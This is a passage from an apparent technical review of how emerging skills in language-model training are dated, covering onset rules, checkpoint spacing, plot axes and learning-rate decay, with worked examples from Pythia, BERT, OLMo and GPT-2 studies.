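Dating a skill by the last checkpoint below the threshold is also misleading when a model loses the skill. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached an induction score of 0.93 early in training but had fallen to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, the first crossing would date the skill to the first few billion tokens, while the last checkpoint below the threshold would come at 67 billion or later. The copying study avoids this problem by counting a capability only if the final checkpoint has it and by checking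 that models did not revert after the onset.

### Greatest acceleration in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used the acceleration rule to study how BERT learns grammar. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained three copies from different random starting weights and analysed only the first 300,000 steps, because training became unstable later. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

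Chen and colleagues tracked two scores through this drop. The first measured grammatical structure inside the network. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. For each relation, they found the head that most often connected the right pair of words, then combined the accuracy of these heads into one score. The second score was accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 grammar tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and the model is right if it assigns the acceptable one a higher probability.

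The internal score jumped as the loss began to fall steeply, then levelled off. Chen and colleagues call this jump the structure onset. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the same loss drop, at what they call the capabilities onset. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have seen a single event between steps 20,000 and 30,000 instead of these two onsets.

The rule break(f, Δ) places the onset at the step where a score f bends upward most, measured as its gain over the next Δ steps minus its gain over the previous Δ steps. The choice of Δ can change the date substantially. In a hypothetical run, a score rises 10 points between steps 20,000 and 21,000, stays flat until step 50,000, and then rises 60 points at a steady rate over the next 20,000 steps. With Δ = 1,000, the bend is 10 points at step 20,000 and 3 points at step 50,000, so the onset is step 20,000. With Δ = 10,000,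 the bends are 10 and 30 points, so the onset is step 50,000.

A small Δ also makes the date more sensitive to noise. The formula combines three scores, one of them counted twice, so noise of 1 point in each score becomes noise of about 2.4 points in the result. For skill A, the sharpest bend is also about 2.4 points when Δ = 1,000, so noise could easily determine the date. With Δ = 5,000, the bend is about 40 points and the noise hardly matters, but the onset moves from step 7,300 to step 6,300.

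The rule needs scores at t − Δ and t + Δ. When those checkpoints don't exist, Chen and colleagues infer the missing values from the checkpoints they have. In their example, calculating the bend in the loss at step 50,000 with Δ = 5,000 uses values at steps 45,000 and 55,000. If a researcher fills gaps with straight lines, the filled-in curve can bend only at saved checkpoints. When Δ is smaller than the gaps, the onset will therefore always fall exactly on a saved checkpoint, which can make it look more precise than it is. A researcher applying the rule to the loss also has to reverse the sign, because the formula as written would find where the drop levels off.

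Chen and colleagues checked whether their scoring caused the breaks. They replaced the internal score with the amount of attention on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities the model gives to the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Both breaks remained clear. Thresholded scoring is therefore unlikely to explain them, although averaging and the S-shape of a probability can still affect how steep a curve looks.

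Chen and colleagues also checked whether the breaks depended on using training steps as the horizontal axis. If the optimiser had started taking longer steps around step 20,000, the faster change could have produced a break. The planned learning rate gave no reason to expect this, since it warmed up until step 10,000 and then declined linearly. The researchers replotted the curves against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting weights, and the total distance they had travelled, approximated by summing the distances between saved checkpoints. The breaks appeared on all three axes. This check matters for an acceleration rule because stretching the axis can move the sharpest bend, while the first checkpoint above a threshold stays the same on any axis that keeps the checkpoints in order.

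The order of the two onsets probably doesn't depend on the rule. The internal score rose almost entirely within a brief window. If BLiMP accuracy rose more slowly, the acceleration rule would have dated its onset early relative to its midpoint, so a midpoint rule would put the two onsets further apart. Another group's public BERT runs could not confirm the timing because their checkpoints were too far apart.

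Changing the training gives stronger evidence that the structure matters. Chen and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. When they kept it on throughout, neither onset appeared clearly, and BLiMP accuracy after 100,000 steps was 67% instead of 74%. When they removed the penalty after a short time, the structure onset shifted, and the capabilities onset still came after it. Across 25 finished BERT runs, however, the internal score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy, so the finished models alone would not have revealed the link.

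### Jump time and sharpness

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, use a fitted curve to measure how sudden a jump is as well as when it happens. They fit

accuracy = a × Erf(s × (t − t\*)) + b,

where Erf is the error function described earlier. The values of a and b come from the range of the score. If accuracy runs from 0% to 100%, both are ½, and if guessing already gives 50%, a is ¼ and b is ¾. The fit then has to find only the jump time t\*, when accuracy is halfway up, and the sharpness s. The steepest slope of the curve is 2as/√π, and it occurs at t\*. By this measure, skill A in the earlier example is twice as sharp as skill B. Giving a jump time and a sharpness for each skill would have warned readers that their order depended on the threshold.

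Sharpness is measured per step, so if a run takes twice as many steps to go through the same changes, every jump becomes half as sharp. Miller and colleagues therefore also compare the jump on new examples with the jump on the training examples. Relative sharpness is the sharpness on new examples divided by the sharpness on training examples. The relative gap is the jump time on new examples divided by the jump time on training examples, minus 1. If training accuracy jumps at step 1,000 with a sharpness of 0.01 and accuracy on new examples jumps at step 5,000 with a sharpness of 0.002, the relative gap is 4 and the relative sharpness is 0.2.

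Runs with a longer relative gap before grokking had a gentler jump, in both absolute and relative terms. This held in the student-teacher model of Levi and colleagues and in a small network that learned whether a set of bits added up to an odd or an even number. In the small network, adding random bits unrelated to the answer lengthened the delay.

For the student-teacher model, they sketch an explanation for the absolute measure. The slope of the accuracy curve is how fast the loss falls multiplied by how strongly accuracy responds to the loss. That response is about the same in every run at the jump, but the loss falls more slowly when the delay is long. The method needs an S-shaped curve, which they found in their own experiments but did not establish for grokking in general.

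In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a made-up language in which word endings stand for properties such as "big" or "many". The prompt defined the endings, showed three of the four combinations, and asked for the fourth on a new word. They fitted a logistic curve to each score and dated the onset by where the curve crossed a threshold, so one lucky checkpoint has much less influence on the date. They refitted the curve to 300 random resamples of the test items to get an interval for each date.

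For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accuracy at choosing the right word from four options passed chance (25%) at 1,464 billion tokens, with a 95% interval of 1,270 to 1,675 billion. With new test items, the same method gave 1,790 billion, outside the interval. The interval comes from resampling one set of items, so it reflects chance variation within that set but not every way a new set can differ. When Yang and colleagues replaced the word endings with short codes, the date fell to 143 billion tokens, about a tenth of the original.

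Whether an event gets a date also depends on the threshold. From 3,586 billion tokens onward, the model wrote the correct word without being given options in at least 15% of cases. The released model did so in only 30% of cases, so with a 50% threshold the skill would not have counted as emerging. A fitted curve can also date an event that nobody has observed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the fit placed the same 15% crossing at 8,400 billion tokens, although the record ends at about 5,000 billion.

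### Change points

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP at checkpoints up to step 30,800. For each of the 67 grammar tests, they measured how much higher the model's surprisal was on the unacceptable sentences than on the acceptable ones, and dated the opening of this gap with two change-point methods. One was the difference in means defined above, which they call CUSUM. The other, from the software library ruptures, splits the record so that the scores within each part are as alike as possible, and can detect a change in spread as well as in the average.

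The table groups the tests by the sign of the gap in the first and last 30% of checkpoints and gives each group's average change point in steps.

| Group | Tests | CUSUM | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

With CUSUM, separation began about 13,000 steps later for tests the model got right only late than for tests it got right from the start, a statistically significant difference. With ruptures, the difference was under 800 steps. Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it distinguished the groups more clearly. That is a weak reason because they had formed the groups from the same gap curves, so a method that reproduces the grouping doesn't independently confirm it.

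The two methods disagree even more on individual tests. For a test of questions about the object of a verb, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750. For a test of causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and ruptures gives step 8,200. Nearly all the CUSUM dates are before step 3,100 or after step 12,900, probably because of the formula. If a score rises in a straight line over evenly spaced checkpoints, the difference between the two means is half the total rise wherever the split falls. Noise then determines the date, and it has the most influence near the ends, where one of the means covers only a few checkpoints. The problem with the ruptures dates is that they take only five values across all the tests, from 3,450 to 9,750, which suggests that the search considered few possible splits.

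Manna and colleagues conclude that the model organises its grammar in a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The average dates from ruptures fit this, but almost none of the individual CUSUM dates fall in that window. The weights support the conclusion better, because the sizes of the attention matrices began to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000, which can be observed without an onset rule.

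A change-point method can also mistake a temporary peak for a lasting shift. *The Ignition Index* (2026) tracks a measure derived from fitted S-curves across 19 checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The method detected a change at step 256, where the average rose from 40 to 66. But from step 4,000 the measure mostly stayed between 10 and 30, below its average before that change. The paper attributes a value at step 1,000 to a probable error in fitting noisy curves. A few such values can raise the average of a short record.

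## How precisely can saved checkpoints fix a date?

Saved checkpoints can only place a change between two points in training. The width of that interval depends on how often the developers saved the model and on how many of those copies the researchers tested. In the work described here it ranges from a few million tokens to about two trillion. Researchers who need a narrower interval have to restart training from a checkpoint and save more often.

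### What two checkpoints can show

If a model fails an onset rule at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, the onset lies somewhere between them. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a skill first seen at step 42,000 appeared after step 41,000. Reporting the midpoint, 41,500, gives an error of at most 500 steps, while reporting the first successful checkpoint gives a date that is 500 steps late on average. Both figures assume that noise has not pushed a score across the threshold.

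The gap between checkpoints also limits what they can show about speed. Suppose a score is 5% at step 41,000 and 85% at step 42,000. The rise may have taken 20 steps or nearly all 1,000, but the plotted line is the same either way, and it looks nearly vertical if the gap is narrow on the plot. The finding that Pythia models learned to copy between two neighbouring checkpoints therefore shows that the jump took at most 1,000 steps, but it doesn't set a minimum.

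Skills learned between the same two checkpoints seem to emerge together. If a model learns to close brackets at step 41,050 and to close quotation marks at step 41,900, both skills first appear in the checkpoint at step 42,000, and you can't tell from the checkpoints which came first. Chen and colleagues made the same point about BERT, where events late in training may seem simultaneous because the checkpoints are sparse.

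A model can also gain and lose a skill between two consecutive checkpoints. A skill that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of overlapping one of Pythia's regular checkpoints, and even then it would appear at only one, so a researcher could easily mistake it for noise.

Models can temporarily lose knowledge during training. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter model and tracked their surprisal (the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms) on a million tokens of unseen text. Among the tokens that the models predicted best at the end of training, 269 also ranked in the top 5% for forgetting. For 92% of these, surprisal rose suddenly by more than 2.5 at some point and later recovered, meaning the probability of the correct token temporarily fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value.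 Tests run only before the rise and after the recovery would have missed the drop.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found similar gains and losses inside a network. They compared three checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, saved after roughly 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, using a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of internal features for several checkpoints. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would harm the model's grammar at each checkpoint, and expressed the three effects as shares of their total.

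One feature, which responds to the word piece "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered early, hardly mattered at 4 billion tokens, and mattered again at the end. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have suggested that it mattered throughout. Another feature, which detects multi-word nouns, had shares of 0, 1 and 0. It could have stopped mattering at any time in the 282 billion tokens after the middle checkpoint. A feature that came and went within that stretch would not appear in the results.

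### The checkpoints that researchers use

Pythia has 154 checkpoints, whose step numbers double up to 512 and then increase by 1,000. The gap between checkpoints is therefore as large as the current step number early in training and a small fraction of it later. A change near step 1,500 can be dated only to within a 1,000-step interval, which is about two-thirds of the step number. Near step 100,000, the same interval is only 1% of the step number.

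Chang and colleagues objected to schedules that switch abruptly from one spacing to another. They let the gap grow in a straight line with the step number, and worked out where the checkpoints should fall:

1. Let s(t) be the number of steps between checkpoints around step t. It starts at s₀ and reaches s₁ at the final step T, so s(t) = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) × t/T.
2. The number of checkpoints per step is 1/s(t). Adding this up from step 0 to step t gives the number saved so far, n = T/(s₁ − s₀) × ln(1 + (s₁ − s₀) × t/(s₀ × T)).
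3. Solving for t gives the step of the nth checkpoint, t = s₀ × T/(s₁ − s₀) × (e^(n(s₁ − s₀)/T) − 1).

With gaps of 100 steps at the start and 25,000 at the end of a million-step run, the formula becomes t = 4,016 × (e^(0.0249n) − 1). This puts checkpoints at steps 101, 205 and so on up to 981,536, for a total of 222 including step 0. Each gap is about 2.5% of the sum of the step number and 4,016, so it is 126 steps at step 1,000 and 2,600 steps at step 100,000. Late in the run, a change can be dated to within an interval of about 2.5% of the step at which it occurs.

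Researchers often test fewer checkpoints than the developers released. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 27 of Pythia's checkpoints, spaced 10,000 steps apart from step 3,000 onward. It also used 21 checkpoints from the first and longest training stage of OLMo 3, a newer open model with 7 billion parameters. These start at steps 0 and 1,000, after which the step number doubles up to 1,024,000, with a few more checkpoints before the stage ends at step 1,413,814. If that stage covered all 5.9 trillion tokens of the model's pre-training text, each step used about 4.2 million tokens.

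The table shows the interval, in billions of tokens, to which each set of checkpoints would narrow the date of a change at each of three moments.

| Checkpoints | Change at 0.1 billion tokens | At 3 billion | At 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all 154 | 0.07–0.13 | 2.1–4.2 | 29.4–31.5 |
| Pythia, subset of 27 | 0.07–0.13 | 2.1–6.3 | 27.3–48.2 |
| Scheme with 222 checkpoints | 0.096–0.102 | 2.98–3.06 | 29.8–30.6 |
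| OLMo 3, subset of 21 | 0–4.2 | 0–4.2 | 17–34 |

The run with 222 checkpoints gives the narrowest intervals partly because it was short, at 33 billion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion. The OLMo 3 subset is by far the coarsest. Its largest gap, from step 512,000 to step 1,024,000, covers about 2.1 trillion tokens, or 36% of the stage.

Missing early checkpoints can hide a phase of learning. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked how strongly models preferred correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia they found a flat start, a rise beginning by about 100 million tokens, and a plateau. They could not see the start of the rise in OLMo 3, because it has no public checkpoints that early. They describe only two phases for the previous generation, OLMo 2, but their first checkpoint for that model is also at step 1,000, so the flat phase may have ended before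 then.

They also conclude that models learn word forms before their internal representations of words settle. In OLMo 3, the word-form scores levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and the representations settled at about 2 trillion. The second date is imprecise because the neighbouring checkpoints are at 1.1 and 4.3 trillion tokens, but the order is the same for any date in that range.

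Some other public models have too few early checkpoints to date capabilities that emerge early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's output layer develops, required several checkpoints around step 1,000. It rejected TinyLlama, whose first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3, whose checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. Pythia has early checkpoints, but *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) dropped them to keep an evenly spaced set. Even spacing suits comparisons across the run but puts everything in the first 2.1 billion tokens into one interval.

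### Dating induction heads

Converting steps into tokens often introduces small errors. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the exact figure of 2,097,152 tokens per Pythia step, but many papers round it to 2 million. Bayazit and colleagues label Pythia's final checkpoint as 286 billion tokens, which is 143,000 steps × 2 million. The exact step size gives about 300 billion, a difference of more than six regular checkpoints.

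Step numbers from early papers need particular care. Biderman and colleagues replaced a preliminary version of Pythia in March 2023. In that version, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of 4 million tokens, so the same number of steps could represent twice as much text.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 models, saving dozens of snapshots of each during training. They measured how much a model gained from earlier text by subtracting its average loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. They reported that this score improved suddenly at "precisely the same point" as the induction heads formed. With dozens of snapshots per model, they could only establish that both changes happened between the same two snapshots. Their change to the architecture, described earlier,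 is better evidence that induction heads and the improved score are linked.

Barez and colleagues report that induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to Pythia steps 1,190 to 2,380. The only regular checkpoint in that range is at step 2,000. If Pythia followed the same timing, its checkpoints would show no induction heads at step 1,000, partly formed ones at step 2,000 and complete ones at step 3,000. Nobody could tell from these three checkpoints whether the heads formed steadily or in a burst.

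The timing may well differ, however. For Pythia's batches, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This may extrapolate beyond the settings they fitted, but the first generation of OLMo also fell outside the window, passing the copying threshold only after 8 billion tokens. Researchers therefore need to test the model they are studying instead of using a date from another one.

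If Pythia's developers had spaced their checkpoints using the formula from Chang and colleagues, with gaps growing from 10 steps to 6,000, they would have saved 153 checkpoints, one fewer than they did. The gap around step 1,500 would have been about 74 steps instead of 1,000. But the checkpoints would have been further apart than Pythia's from about step 23,000 onward, and six times as far apart at the end.

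### How the horizontal axis changes the shape

Many plots of training show steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. A change that starts at step t − w/2 and ends at step t + w/2 has a width of ln((t + w/2)/(t − w/2)) on a natural-log axis, which is close to w/t when w is much smaller than t. If two changes take the same number of steps, the later one therefore looks sharper.

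In a run of 143,000 steps, a change that lasts 2,000 steps takes up 1.4% of the width of a linear axis, whenever it happens. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, a change from step 3,000 to 5,000 takes up 4.3% of the width, while one from step 99,000 to 101,000 takes up 0.17%, which is barely thicker than the plotted line.

Steady progress can look like emergence when training time is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a score equals the percentage of the run completed. If the axis spans five orders of magnitude, the first 80% of the plot covers the rise from about 0% to 10%, and the last 20% covers the rise from 10% to 100%. The curve looks flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

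A linear axis distorts in the other direction, squeezing the early part of the run into a narrow strip. Bayazit and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and they call this a phase transition. On a linear axis, the rise takes up 1.3% of the plot's width and looks vertical. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, it takes up nearly 30%, because the token count grows 31-fold. They also noticed that the model learned some kinds of agreement, such as with irregular plurals, before harder ones, which fits a gradual rise.

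*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tests whether a change is still visible without a logarithmic axis. The researchers trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text, marked each word as correct if it occurred in Shakespeare, and counted the correct and incorrect words in every stretch of 21 words. They compared the spread of these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. Several measures changed together around epochs 230–250 when plotted against training time on a linear axis (an epoch is one pass through the training text).

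Because the axis is linear, logarithmic compression can't have created the sharp look. The paper doesn't compare its curves with a smooth alternative, though, so they don't show that the change was fast. The average length of correct words also rose along an S-shaped curve, from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400, a quarter of the recorded steps. The paper uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, although an epoch normally takes many steps, so the unit of the date is also uncertain.

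The measures are also less independent than the paper claims. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a 21-word stretch has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the mean is 1 − p. As p rises, this ratio falls from near 1 to well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words, which equals p, rises towards 1. The paper presents this "dispersion flip" as a sign of reorganisation, but it would occur even if the share of correct words rose at a perfectly steady rate. A steady rise would not explain the brief reversals in the curves, but the paper does not test whether those exceed the noise.

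If a paper gives the width of a change along with its date, readers can judge the change's speed on any axis. Miller and colleagues do something similar with sharpness.

### A change point at step 256

The change point at step 256 in *The Ignition Index* shows how many sources of error can combine in one date. The paper fits an S-curve to how well a researcher can read grammatical information from each layer of the network, and uses the curve's steepness as its measure.

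The researcher tested 19 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two up to 512, then 1,000, 2,000 and further doublings to 64,000, and finally 143,000. The measure was still low at step 128 and higher at step 256, so the change would have happened within those 128 steps, or between 268 and 537 million tokens. That interval is narrow compared with the whole run, but the later step is twice the earlier one. The checkpoints are also spaced very unevenly, with nine of the 19 in the first 0.1% of training and none between step 64,000 and the final step, a gap that covers the last 55%.

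The interval assumes that a change occurred. The suspect value at step 1,000 was close to 300, the maximum the fitting procedure allows. The other nine checkpoints after the change point average about 40, the same as the checkpoints before it. The shift in the average therefore comes entirely from one probable fitting error. The same method found no change point in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

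The paper concludes that the shift came well before induction heads formed, which it dates to about step 2,000, citing Olsson and colleagues. Their paper predates Pythia, so it could not have given a Pythia step number, though step 2,000 falls inside the window reported from their work. But if Aoyama and colleagues' formula is more accurate, the heads formed between steps 256 and 512, in the next gap between checkpoints after the shift, and the order would depend on noise in a single checkpoint. Testing the same model for induction heads at the same 19 checkpoints would settle which came first.

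### Thinning the record and training again

Researchers can measure how much a sparse set of checkpoints affects a date by scoring every available checkpoint, removing some, and dating the skill again. This takes only extra scoring. In an invented run with Pythia's regular spacing, a model has a skill at steps 41,000 to 43,000, loses it from 44,000 to 47,000, and has it again from 48,000 onward. A researcher who tests steps 33,000, 43,000 and 53,000, as in the subset of 27, would see the skill appear once, between 33,000 and 43,000. Another who tests steps 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 would see it appear once, between 40,000 and 50,000. If each used the midpoint as the date, their dates would differ by 7,000 steps, and both would miss the loss.

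Dating a change more finely than the saved checkpoints allow requires more training. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the training step as the control parameter of a phase transition in a Pythia model, like temperature when water boils. A physicist can raise the temperature in ever smaller steps near the boiling point. Similarly, researchers can load the last checkpoint before the change, continue the original training, and save every 10 steps until the next checkpoint.

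Filling one regular gap between Pythia checkpoints means repeating 1,000 training steps, or 0.7% of the run. Saving every 10 steps produces 100 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, each copy of a 12-billion-parameter model takes 24 gigabytes, so the set takes 2.4 terabytes. Scoring each copy during the run and then deleting it avoids the storage but prevents rescoring it later with a better test. Filling the largest gap in the OLMo 3 subset would mean repeating more than a third of the first stage, so it would be sensible to check first for unused public checkpoints in between.

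To follow the original run, the resumed run also needs the same batches in the same order, the same learning rate at each step, and the optimiser's state. Most optimisers keep running averages of recent updates for every weight. If these restart from zero, the first steps can differ enough to cause a jump that the original run didn't have. Researchers can check for such differences by comparing the end of the resumed run with the next original checkpoint.

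Judging from Pythia, overlapping training logs can agree closely but don't always. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* joined overlapping logs from the original Pythia runs. For the 1-billion-parameter model, whose training restarted, the losses in the overlaps differed by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, effectively zero. For the 410-million-parameter model, they differed by up to 0.019.

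For small models, it may be simpler to train from scratch and save checkpoints often. Chang and colleagues' experiments took about 2,220 hours on a single graphics processor. Five training runs of two and a half weeks each account for about 2,100 of those hours, which leaves little more than 100 for scoring all 1,110 checkpoints. Dense scoring therefore takes little compute compared with training, at least for a model of that size.

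Whether a finer date is worth the extra checkpoints depends on the claim. Ten-step precision can show which of two events came first in one run, or reduce the amount of text that might have caused a change, from 2.1 billion tokens to 21 million. It adds little to a claim about when an architecture usually learns a skill. For that, a second run with ordinary checkpoints is more useful than a hundred extra checkpoints from the first.

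## Why do scores jump when the learning rate is lowered?

At a high learning rate, the weights keep overshooting their best values, which adds a roughly constant amount to the loss, called the noise floor. The noise floor shrinks roughly in proportion to the learning rate. When developers lower the rate late in a run, most of the noise floor disappears within a small part of training. Scores can then jump even if the model had been improving steadily.

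### The noise floor for one weight

Take a model with a single weight, and let x be its distance from the best value. Suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by ½hx², where h is the curvature, a measure of how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient, or slope, at x is hx. Each training step estimates the gradient from one batch of text, so the estimate has a random error with mean zero and variance s². At learning rate r, one step changes the distance from x to

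x − r(hx + error) = (1 − rh)x − r × error.

The pull towards the best value weakens as x gets smaller, but the error does not, so the weight never settles. The size of the remaining oscillation follows in four steps:

1. Let V be the average of x². The pull multiplies V by (1 − rh)², and the error, which is independent of x, adds r²s².
2. In a steady state, V is the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − rh)²V + r²s².
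3. Since 1 − (1 − rh)² = rh(2 − rh), this gives V = r·s²/(h(2 − rh)).
4. The average excess loss is ½hV = r·s²/(2(2 − rh)).

When rh is small, the excess loss is about r·s²/4. With h = 1 and s = 1, the exact formula gives 0.0263 at r = 0.1 and 0.0025 at r = 0.01, so cutting the learning rate tenfold removes about 90% of the excess loss. The same cut removes slightly more when rh starts out larger.

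The curvature hardly affects the result. In a steeper valley the weight stays closer to the bottom, but each unit of distance adds more loss, and the two effects nearly cancel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, derive the same steady state and give its width, the standard deviation of x, as s/√(h(2/r − h)). (The main text omits a factor of r² from the noise term in one equation, but the result is correct.) They infer that lowering the rate can remove about the same amount of loss however long the high-rate phase lasts.

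They tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained for 10,000 steps. Over the last 1,000 steps, they lowered the learning rate from 0.0006 to a different final value in each run. Except at the smallest final rates, the loss on unseen text was close to 3.145 + 110 × the final rate. By this fit, the noise floor is 0.066 at the full rate, and a tenfold cut would remove 0.059 of that. The straight line is good evidence that the noise floor is proportional to the learning rate, although the optimiser was Adam, which rescales each weight's step and doesn't follow the one-weight formula exactly. For a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient, they derive a noise floor that is also proportional to the learning rate when the rate is small.

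The lowest loss came at a final rate of about 0.00005. Lower final rates gave worse results, probably because the weights need time to settle. After a sudden cut to a new rate r, the gap between the current excess loss and the new floor shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2rh) per step, where h is the curvature in a given direction. With r = 0.01, half the gap closes in about 35 steps if h = 1, but in about 3,500 steps if h = 0.01. A short decay therefore removes the noise in steep directions but leaves some of it in flat ones.

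### Progress along the valley floor

The one-weight model doesn't explain why developers keep the learning rate high for most of a run. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose that the loss of a language model is shaped like a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Training moves the model along the floor while noise bounces it between the sides.

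The loss ½hx² − y, with weights x and y, is a simple example. It is steep in x and falls slowly and steadily as y increases. With learning rate r, each step increases y by r, so k steps of progress in y lower the loss by rk. Meanwhile, gradient noise with standard deviation s makes x oscillate, which adds about r·s²/4 to the loss. Doubling the learning rate doubles both the rate of progress in y and the added loss that hides it.

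Wen and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the expected loss is close to the loss on the valley floor plus an amount proportional to the current learning rate, and the position along the floor depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. The proof assumes a straight valley, plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, and noise only across the valley. They conjecture that the result holds more widely. If it does, any checkpoint's score depends on both the model's accumulated progress and the learning rate when the checkpoint was saved.

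To look for a valley in the loss, researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. They then averaged the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. The loss dipped between the two checkpoints, as it would if they lay on opposite sides of a valley. When the researchers instead lowered the learning rate from 20 billion tokens onward, the loss of the mixtures fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

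Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found that the loss fell modestly at the constant rate and then dropped sharply during the decay, both in a 160-million-parameter language model and in an image classifier with only 334,000 parameters. The drop is therefore not specific to language or to large models. They also describe a rival explanation by Schaipp and colleagues (2025), which does not involve a river valley. Schaipp and colleagues noticed that the loss curves of large language models resemble a theoretical bound for much simpler, bowl-shaped problems. The choice between the two explanations matters little for dating a skill, because both predict that the loss falls when the learning rate does.

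The size of the fall may depend on the skill. Wen and colleagues suggest that predictable text shapes the valley floor and uncertain text shapes the steep sides. In their toy language, each sentence names a city and then one of its residents, and each city has its own distribution of names. They prove that the curvature associated with a city, summed over its weights, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. The curvature is 0 if every resident has the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common.

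They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on such sentences with a constant or a decaying learning rate. The decay helped more on cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.39). On cities with predictable names, the model with the decayed rate did slightly worse on average. If this carries over to benchmarks, which the experiment did not test, a decay should cause a larger jump on tasks with many plausible continuations than on recall of fixed facts.

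### Three dates for one skill

In an invented run, the loss on a test of some skill is 2.0 − 0.1T on the valley floor, where T is the number of tokens, in trillions, trained at the peak rate. Noise at the peak rate adds 0.3 to this loss, and the model passes the test when its loss falls to 1.5. For simplicity, assume that developers can lower the rate to zero instantly and that this removes all of the added loss.

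| Tokens (trillions) | Loss on the valley floor | Loss at the constant rate | Loss if cooled at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A run kept at a constant learning rate passes the threshold at 8 trillion tokens. The earliest a run could pass is 5 trillion, if the learning rate were lowered then. If the developers happen to lower it at 6 trillion, the loss drops from 1.7 to 1.4, so the record shows a jump and an onset at 6 trillion. But the model was moving along the floor of the loss valley no faster at that point than at any other.

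Any cooldown started between 5 and 8 trillion tokens would produce a jump where it starts. The width of this window is the noise floor (0.3) divided by the speed of progress along the valley (0.1 per trillion tokens), or 3 trillion tokens. Progress usually slows during training, which widens the window. If it slowed to 0.02 per trillion tokens, the same noise floor could shift the date by 15 trillion tokens, and a floor of 0.066, the estimate from the GPT-2 experiment, would still shift it by 3.3 trillion.

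Lowering the learning rate too early delays onset instead. If the developers cut the rate tenfold at 4 trillion tokens and then continue training, the noise floor falls to 0.03 and the loss to 1.63. But progress along the valley also slows tenfold, to 0.01 per trillion tokens. The model needs another 13 trillion tokens to pass, so its onset is at 17 trillion, more than twice as late as in the constant-rate run.

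The final loss can also depend on when the decay starts. At high learning rates the loss sometimes spikes and then recovers. When Wen and colleagues began the decay of a 100-million-parameter model just after a spike, its final loss was 0.02 higher than when they began it earlier. In the invented run, that difference corresponds to 0.2 trillion tokens of progress. A researcher who starts a decay branch just after a spike could therefore get a later date for a skill.

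A thresholded score can make the jump larger. In the earlier exact-match example, if lowering the learning rate raised per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, the score on ten-token answers would rise from 35% to 60%.

### How the schedule shapes the jump

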